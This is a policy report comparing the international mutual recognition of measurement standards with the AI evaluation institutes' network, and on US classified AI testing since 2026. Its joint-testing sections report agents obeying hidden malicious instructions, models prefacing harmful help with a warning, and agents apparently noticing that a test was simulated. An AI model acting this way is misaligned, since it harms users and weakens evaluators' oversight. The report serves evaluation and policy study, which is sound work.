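The arrangement commits the institutes but not their governments, so a regulator can still refuse a foreign certificate. It gained influence partly because other organisations chose to rely on it. In 2013 the international body for laboratory accreditation named the database as a convenient source of accepted measurements, which linked about 49,000 commercial laboratories to the system.

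By April 2015 the arrangement covered institutes from 94 countries and economies, as well as four international organisations. Participants had registered 1,319 comparisons and almost 24,000 approved claims. European institutes held about 45 per cent of the claims, and African institutes about 2 per cent. Most countries could therefore use the system, but a few did much of its most advanced work.

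### What the arrangement saves, and for whom

Henson gives three examples of savings, which come from KRISS, the Korean measurement institute. A Korean company was building two oil platforms for use in Russia, where the rules required about 10,000 instruments to have calibrations traceable to Russian national standards. The Russian institute let the company calibrate them in Korea because both countries took part in the arrangement, and this saved $16 million. On a similar project for an oil company operating in the United States, Korean calibrations saved $11 million. A Mexican car parts manufacturer saved $5 million on an order from India by relying on calibrations traceable to the Korean institute.

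These savings total $32 million, more than twice BIPM's budget for 2026. But an institute with an interest in the arrangement picked the examples, so they cannot be used to estimate the gain to world trade. They do show that mutual recognition makes a good national laboratory more valuable to exporters and also makes it easier for another country to do without one. KRISS became more useful to Korean exporters once Russia and the United States accepted its work, while the Mexican manufacturer did not need a laboratory in its own country.

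The arrangement removed a small advantage that American manufacturers had from being closer to the only laboratory some of their regulators trusted. In return, American exporters could use NIST certificates in more places, and NIST had fewer foreign instruments to calibrate.

The leading institutes had expected the work to ease after the early years, but it never did. Old comparisons have to be repeated, new members need reviews, and the institutes were still registering about 40 new key comparisons a year. Henson reports that a small number of institutes did a disproportionate share of the work. Countries that had not joined the treaty could take part for as little as a tenth of the minimum contribution for full members, until the General Conference doubled the fee in 2011. A review later made nine recommendations, and the institutes had carried out most of them by the end of 2018, according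 to BIPM.

### The network of AI institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began at a meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its *Mission statement* (2024) sets out plans to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries, but qualifies all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so sharing the results of a national test, for instance, was optional.

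The statement did not set up a common fund. Delegates pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). That would pay for research on those two harms, but not for a permanent staff to organise comparisons.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and Britain's new role as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", which Britain and the United States had already dropped from the names of their own institutes.

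Some members see the network as a source of national influence. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the network would help the country "lead from the front". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the American centre with founding the network. The centre says its aims in taking part include promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

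By February 2026 the members agreed that evaluators should state their objectives in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report uncertainty. They had not settled how flexible a common report template should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The question matters for mutual recognition because institutes cannot easily check each other's claims if they describe their tests differently.

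In July 2026, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for independent evaluators who run existing tests. It does not cover evaluations of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, or tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, although the members had planned in 2024 to work on that together.

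### One model, three laboratories

The first joint test came closest to a metrologist's comparison. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Singapore | Britain | United States |
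|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

For GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the American one. The institutes compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much they allowed the model to write.

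The American and British institutes reported margins of 0.5 and 0.6 points, which match the standard errors for a test of about 1,300 questions, the size of GSM8K. Such margins reflect only the choice of questions, so they did not account for the differences in software, which had shifted Singapore's score by 6.3 points. The institutes discovered the problem only because they had compared results.

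For SQuAD2.0, which includes questions the text does not answer, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The American institute gave detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the British institute gave basic instructions and no examples. The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, more than ten times the margins the American and British institutes reported, so anyone who saw only one score would think it much more precise than it was.

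The highest and lowest scores may both be right. The American score is closer to what the model can do with careful prompting, and the British score is closer to what a casual user might get. The network's 2026 guidance allows for this by recommending that evaluators always score answers in the same way but decide how far to standardise prompts according to what they want to learn. A metrologist would go further and treat best performance and ordinary performance as two separate quantities.

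### Ten languages and different laws

The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests with slightly different computing set-ups.

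Human reviewers found an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. In privacy, though, English scored below the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

Each institute reviewed one to three languages. A low score in Korean could therefore mean that the model behaved worse in Korean or that the Korean reviewers were stricter. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80 per cent of the mismatches with English to real differences in the models' answers, but the same reviewers made that judgement.

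Some disagreements arose because national laws differ. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, 50 years after Eliot's death. British law protects a work for 70 years after the author dies, so the same answer could help someone break the law in London but not in Toronto. Calibration cannot remove this kind of difference, so the institutes would have to state which country's law a score is based on.

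In the same exercise, a third AI model also graded the answers, and it disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. Often, the tested model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help anyway, and the AI grader had accepted the answer because of the warning.

### Agents that steal, leak and hack

The third exercise, which the network published at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, tested AI agents. The United States did not take part, although the participants used hacking tests that its centre had adapted. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of tests.

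In the first, led by Singapore, two models worked in nine languages with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, while others were harmless but exposed the model to hidden instructions or private data. The stronger model behaved safely in 46 per cent of tasks on average and the weaker one in 23 per cent, far below the rates in the earlier conversation test. With only 156 tasks per language, the stronger model's score in any one language had a standard error of about four percentage points. Even in English, the stronger model's pass rate differs slightly between the national analyses, at 57.1 per cent in Canada's and 60 per cent in France's.

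A safe result did not always show good judgement. Agents were less likely to obey hidden malicious instructions in Farsi than in English, but Canada's reviewers think the models simply followed Farsi less well. The reviewers expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their capabilities improve. In a few English tasks, the agents also seemed to realise that the situation was simulated.

AI graders were even less reliable with agents than with conversations. The two graders disagreed with people in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. For example, if an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people counted this as a failure, but some AI graders did not.

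The second set of tests measured hacking ability. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use made almost no difference. Faults in the test environment may have mattered more. On one of the two benchmarks, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one task gave the name of a file as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts.

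Seah and colleagues' report is also inconsistent about which model gets worse when its answers are made more random. It is Model E in the main analysis but Model F in the list of key findings. Experts from other regions would have a good chance of catching such an error if the network reviewed reports as carefully as BIPM's members review claims.

Smaller groups of members have also begun to work together. In June 2026, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) published a follow-up on agents that leak sensitive data during routine work, when nobody is trying to trick them.

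### What recognition of AI tests would require

The AI network could begin mutual recognition without a new treaty, since laboratory directors signed the 1999 arrangement themselves. But those directors could rely on a treaty organisation, the BIPM, to keep the database and coordinate reviews. The AI network relies on the British government for coordination, and a future government might lose interest. Judging by the BIPM's budget, a permanent bureau need not be expensive, though it would cost more than the American testing centre's $10 million appropriation.

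The network would also need a reference test that members repeat regularly. In one respect this is easier for AI than for electrical resistance, because a resistor can change on its way between laboratories, whereas every institute can download an identical copy of an open model. Differences in hardware, or in how the institutes compress the model to save memory, can still affect the results. The test questions are harder to keep stable. The institutes knew in 2024 that GSM8K was probably too easy to separate the best models, and secret questions become less useful each time another laboratory sees them.

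The network could realistically start by recognising a narrow skill, such as an institute's ability to run a multiple-choice benchmark on an open model and get within two points of the other members' results. A regulator could then accept that institute's score without repeating the test, and a developer selling in ten markets might avoid ten rounds of testing. The regulator would still have to decide whether the score was good enough, as a US regulator does when it accepts a Korean pressure gauge.

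Unreleased models are a greater difficulty because British and American testers see them in confidence, so colleagues in Tokyo or Nairobi cannot repeat the work. The United States has also classified some of its testing. Members could still compare their methods on open models and then trust each other to use the same methods on unreleased ones. This would not work for tests that members keep from each other, such as some tests for dangerous knowledge.

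China's absence from the network limits what mutual recognition of tests could achieve. Even if the ten members accepted each other's tests, a Chinese company would still need separate tests to sell in their markets, and their companies might need separate tests to sell in China. The members can download and test China's open models, but they cannot ask Chinese institutes to explain a different result. Chinese membership looks unlikely while the United States treats the network partly as a way to counter authoritarian influence. The two sides might find it easiest to start by comparing results on harmless tasks, such as school mathematics, which would reveal few secrets.

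In the International AI Safety Report, researchers assess published evidence for governments, but they do not certify tests. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes part in the metrologists' arrangement, but is better known for sending inspectors to check countries' declarations about nuclear material. AI inspectors would need governments to give them access to companies' models and computers. They would also need tests that the inspected country trusted, because its government could otherwise blame an unwelcome result on the inspectors' software.

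## Classified testing of frontier AI models in the United States since June 2026

Until spring 2026 the American testing centre, then called CAISI, published some of its findings on leading AI models. In June President Trump assigned the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models have advanced hacking abilities, using classified tests. The administration reportedly also told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on leading models. By December the NSA was reportedly asking AI companies to pause some of their own research. The government has released few documents, so much of what follows relies on anonymous sources in news reports.

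### CAISI's public evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models already mixed measurement with national rivalry. CAISI found that these models were much easier to hijack than American ones. That finding is useful to any company that wants an AI agent to handle its email, but NIST staff also listed dominance over foreign competitors among the reasons for enlarging the centre.

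The evaluations can be both measurement and trade policy, because a figure can be accurate even if a government wanted it for commercial reasons. Bias is more likely to come from the choice of what to test and publish. If an evaluator measured ten qualities but reported only the three on which its own country's models did better, the report could give a false overall impression even if every figure were accurate.

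Foreign buyers had some protection against this, because DeepSeek's models and CAISI's hijacking code were public and a sceptic could repeat at least part of the work. Nobody outside the government can repeat any part of a classified test.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). In the order, Trump rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but argues that advanced AI raises new national security considerations.

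The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for developers. In outline, the framework has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
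2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA's director, two White House officials and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

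The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

NIST has a small part in this process. The agencies designing it must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, but the order does not name NIST among those the NSA's director is to consult about designating models. The order does not mention CAISI.

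The law firm Ropes & Gray calls it significant that an intelligence agency was chosen to lead the evaluation of commercial AI. It points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public will not be able to comment on the criteria, as it usually can with federal standards. By contrast, a filling station owner can look up the permitted error for a fuel pump in NIST's Handbook 44.

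### The halt to publication and the loss of two directors

On 10 June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story, citing several unnamed people, that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. Later events support their account. According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and the centre was still not publishing its research in November.

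The instruction's scope is less clear. NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation in July, and the company Scale published a chemistry benchmark with the centre in October, so some public work on AI measurement continued.

Also in June, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, saying he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans, according to *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数* (张), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The article adds that CAISI was not central to the affair. CAISI was also not among the agencies named in Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that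 the White House launched in July.

CAISI lost two directors in four months. Collin Burns lasted less than a week in April. Unnamed sources told The Washington Post that officials had forced Burns out because of past work at Anthropic, which was then in conflict with the administration. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to Axios, a Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head and expected to name a permanent one within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

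If the account of Burns's removal is right, the administration let its quarrel with one of the companies the centre tests influence a technical appointment. Fall's resignation shows only that the centre lacked stable leadership while other agencies were setting up the new system.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finalised the voluntary framework around 1 August, the 60-day deadline, but CBS News reported on 10 September that it had not released the text. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. The group's account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress. According to Law360's *Watchdog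 Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, the group accused the government of running a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The government nevertheless refused to release the key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Its letter of 30 October came with an index of 30 records, 60 pages in all, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

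| Withheld records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity law, privileged government communications |
| Draft executive order, cited as covering the legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

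The index shows that the government began telling companies which partners could have early access to a covered model about five weeks before the date on the framework, so the system was operating before its rules were final. The government also maintained that it could not release any part of the 60 pages separately. That is easier to accept for a list of partners, which would reveal to attackers who holds a powerful unreleased model, than for every line of a document explaining a voluntary scheme to companies.

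In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the testing centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News, which carried the story, said the officials wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the two officials are the only source for this arrangement.

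### The NSA and cryptography research

Companies test whether their models can break encryption for much the same reason the NSA tests whether they can hack. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei, who names no sources for this, adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If so, the review is less voluntary in practice than the executive order suggests.

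On 3 December The New York Times reported, again from unnamed sources, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Two unnamed people then told Reuters that Google had paused too. They said that Google's work had almost stopped in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, lists three further rules that the NSA was considering:

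- Security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work.
- Limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with AI.
- A first look for the NSA at any significant code-breaking result.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The companies have confirmed the discoveries but not the pause. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They defended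 such testing on the grounds that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to respond. They had also moved up the switch to newer encryption for their own systems to the first half of 2027.

The discovery has some outside confirmation. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called it new and valid but not an immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

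### Who accepted the security argument

In the theory of securitization, a speaker must persuade an audience that a threat justifies exceptional measures. For AI testing, the companies were the most important audience, because the government wanted access to their models and had no law that could compel them to give it. They largely went along. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption was "a huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide who sees what. Members of Congress and Protect Democracy were less willing to accept the secrecy. In the theory's terms, securitization succeeded with the companies, but for many others it was still only a "securitizing move", an attempt that the audience has not accepted.

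The threat may well be real, and a classified test of hacking ability is not very unusual for an intelligence agency. Other measures went further, including an export order that led a company to withdraw two products from every customer. Governments often require clearances for contractors doing secret work but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. According to Reuters, such a rule would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

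Secrecy also spread from the test questions to the rules of a voluntary scheme, the names of its partners and the reports of a civilian centre. Each extension may have had its own justification, but the government did not publish its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which extensions were necessary.

### What secrecy protects

Some test results are dangerous to disclose. A full report on how a model broke into a power company's network would include instructions for repeating the attack. In cryptography, even a general description of an attack can help a rival, which is why the NSA and IBM kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s.

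Secrecy also stops developers from training their models on the test questions. That is a reason to hide the questions, but not the results, the statistical methods or the names of the people who decide.

The NSA can also use knowledge that a civilian centre lacks. It might build a task around a technique it has seen a foreign intelligence service use, to test whether a model could discover the technique unaided. Publishing the task would reveal what the NSA had seen. VandeHei considers the agency the only part of the federal government with the skills and staff to test top models and handle an encryption crisis, and calls its approach "smart, proactive thinking".

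Security brings attention and resources, but so far the extra priority has gone mainly to the security agencies. Tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters, while the civilian centre has $10 million a year. Some argue that moving the centre closer to the president could bring it more money, but it had received no increase by early December.

### What secrecy costs

Other laboratories can't find mistakes in a test they are unable to repeat. Singapore's institute discovered that its software had understated a model's mathematics score by more than six points only because the American and British institutes had run the same benchmark. An error of that size could easily change a classification. Suppose, with invented figures, that a secret test has 40 hacking tasks, and that a model counts as covered if it can do more than 40 per cent of tasks of that kind. A model that completes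 14 of them scores 35 per cent, with a standard error of:

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 40) ≈ 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 20 to 50 per cent, so the model could be above or below the threshold. An outsider who learned only that the model was "not covered" would not know how close the decision had been.

Classified testing is also likely to reduce trust abroad. Ropes & Gray warns that foreign developers giving their models to an American signals intelligence agency may raise security and data sovereignty concerns in their home countries, and could divide the American and foreign AI industries. A foreign buyer also has little reason to rely on an American verdict without seeing the evidence, especially if it favours American products. Whitehouse's comments suggest that a close ally can still vouch for a secret finding after a private briefing, but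 most countries don't get such briefings.

The benchmarking process covers only cyber capabilities. A model could fall below the hacking threshold and still give dangerous medical advice, help someone make a weapon or pursue aims its developers did not intend. The claim that measurement raises productivity depends most on tests of reliability in hospitals, banks and factories, and the results must be widely published to have that effect. If the best staff and the most access go to secret cyber tests, those reliability tests may suffer even without a ban.

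Classification makes political influence harder to detect. When the Commerce Secretary tried to remove the standards bureau's director over the battery additive AD-X2 in 1953, scientists could examine the bureau's tests and defend them. If the government now held back a model from a company that had offended the president, the public could not tell whether it did so because of the model's test results or because of the quarrel. Nothing published so far shows that this has happened. But the reported reason for Burns's removal and how quickly the June export controls began and ended make it reasonable to ask whether it has, and the government has released nothing that would answer the question.

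One of Reuters' sources said that the pause in cryptography had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories kept working on the same problems, the pause could have used up almost two-thirds of the American lead in that field. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian predicts that foreign companies will do the research that Americans are not allowed to do, because nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". OpenAI and Anthropic found their weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third laboratory could find them too.

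The proposed clearances could also exclude some of the researchers. American AI companies employ experts from around the world, and one source told Reuters that the government might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers, who could then no longer see it. Companies would then have to seek exemptions or leave key research to American staff.

Partial disclosure can make a risk hard to assess. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the NSA called on 2 December for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades, while a separate official statement that day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible, but without the technical details, outsiders could not check which deserved more weight. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography,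 fell sharply.

### Publishing methods without test items

A government can keep a test's contents secret and still publish a great deal about it, as NIST does with face recognition. A report on hacking tests could give the number and general type of tasks, the tools and computing power each model had, the success rate with its uncertainty, and whether a separate team had repeated the test. The NSA would withhold the tasks and the steps the models took.

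One objection to publishing the scores is that they would help criminals choose a model. This is a good reason to withhold them before a model is released. Afterwards, criminals can try the model themselves, so a summary gives them much less help.

Evaluators could run a public test alongside the secret one. The public version would use software flaws that companies have already fixed, and the secret version would use current ones. If 20 models ranked in nearly the same order on both, outsiders would have some evidence that the secret test was sound. Outsiders could also use the public version to check their own methods. Developers would eventually train on the public tasks, so evaluators would have to keep replacing them.

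The government could have outside reviewers with clearances check findings that are too dangerous to summarise. An allied institute such as Britain's AISI could repeat some tests, since it already has a cooperation agreement with the American centre. Reviewers can catch errors, but the public still has to trust their conclusions. The Senate's classified 1978 study of the Data Encryption Standard had the same weakness.

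Secrecy could also have an end date. Once most organisations have replaced a weak form of encryption, publishing the attack does much less harm and lets other researchers learn from it. The companies' target of mid-2027 is too early, because hospitals and small firms will probably take longer to change their systems. The government could set a review date and extend the secrecy if too many systems were still exposed.

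The rules are the easiest part to publish. Companies can train a model to pass a test if they know the questions, but knowing who makes a decision, how long it takes and how to challenge it doesn't help them do that. The government could redact any sensitive threshold in the seven-page framework.

Without a new executive order, the administration could let the testing centre resume publishing on subjects other than cyber capabilities while the NSA kept its hacking tests secret. Order 14409 allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and its classified process applies only to cyber capabilities.
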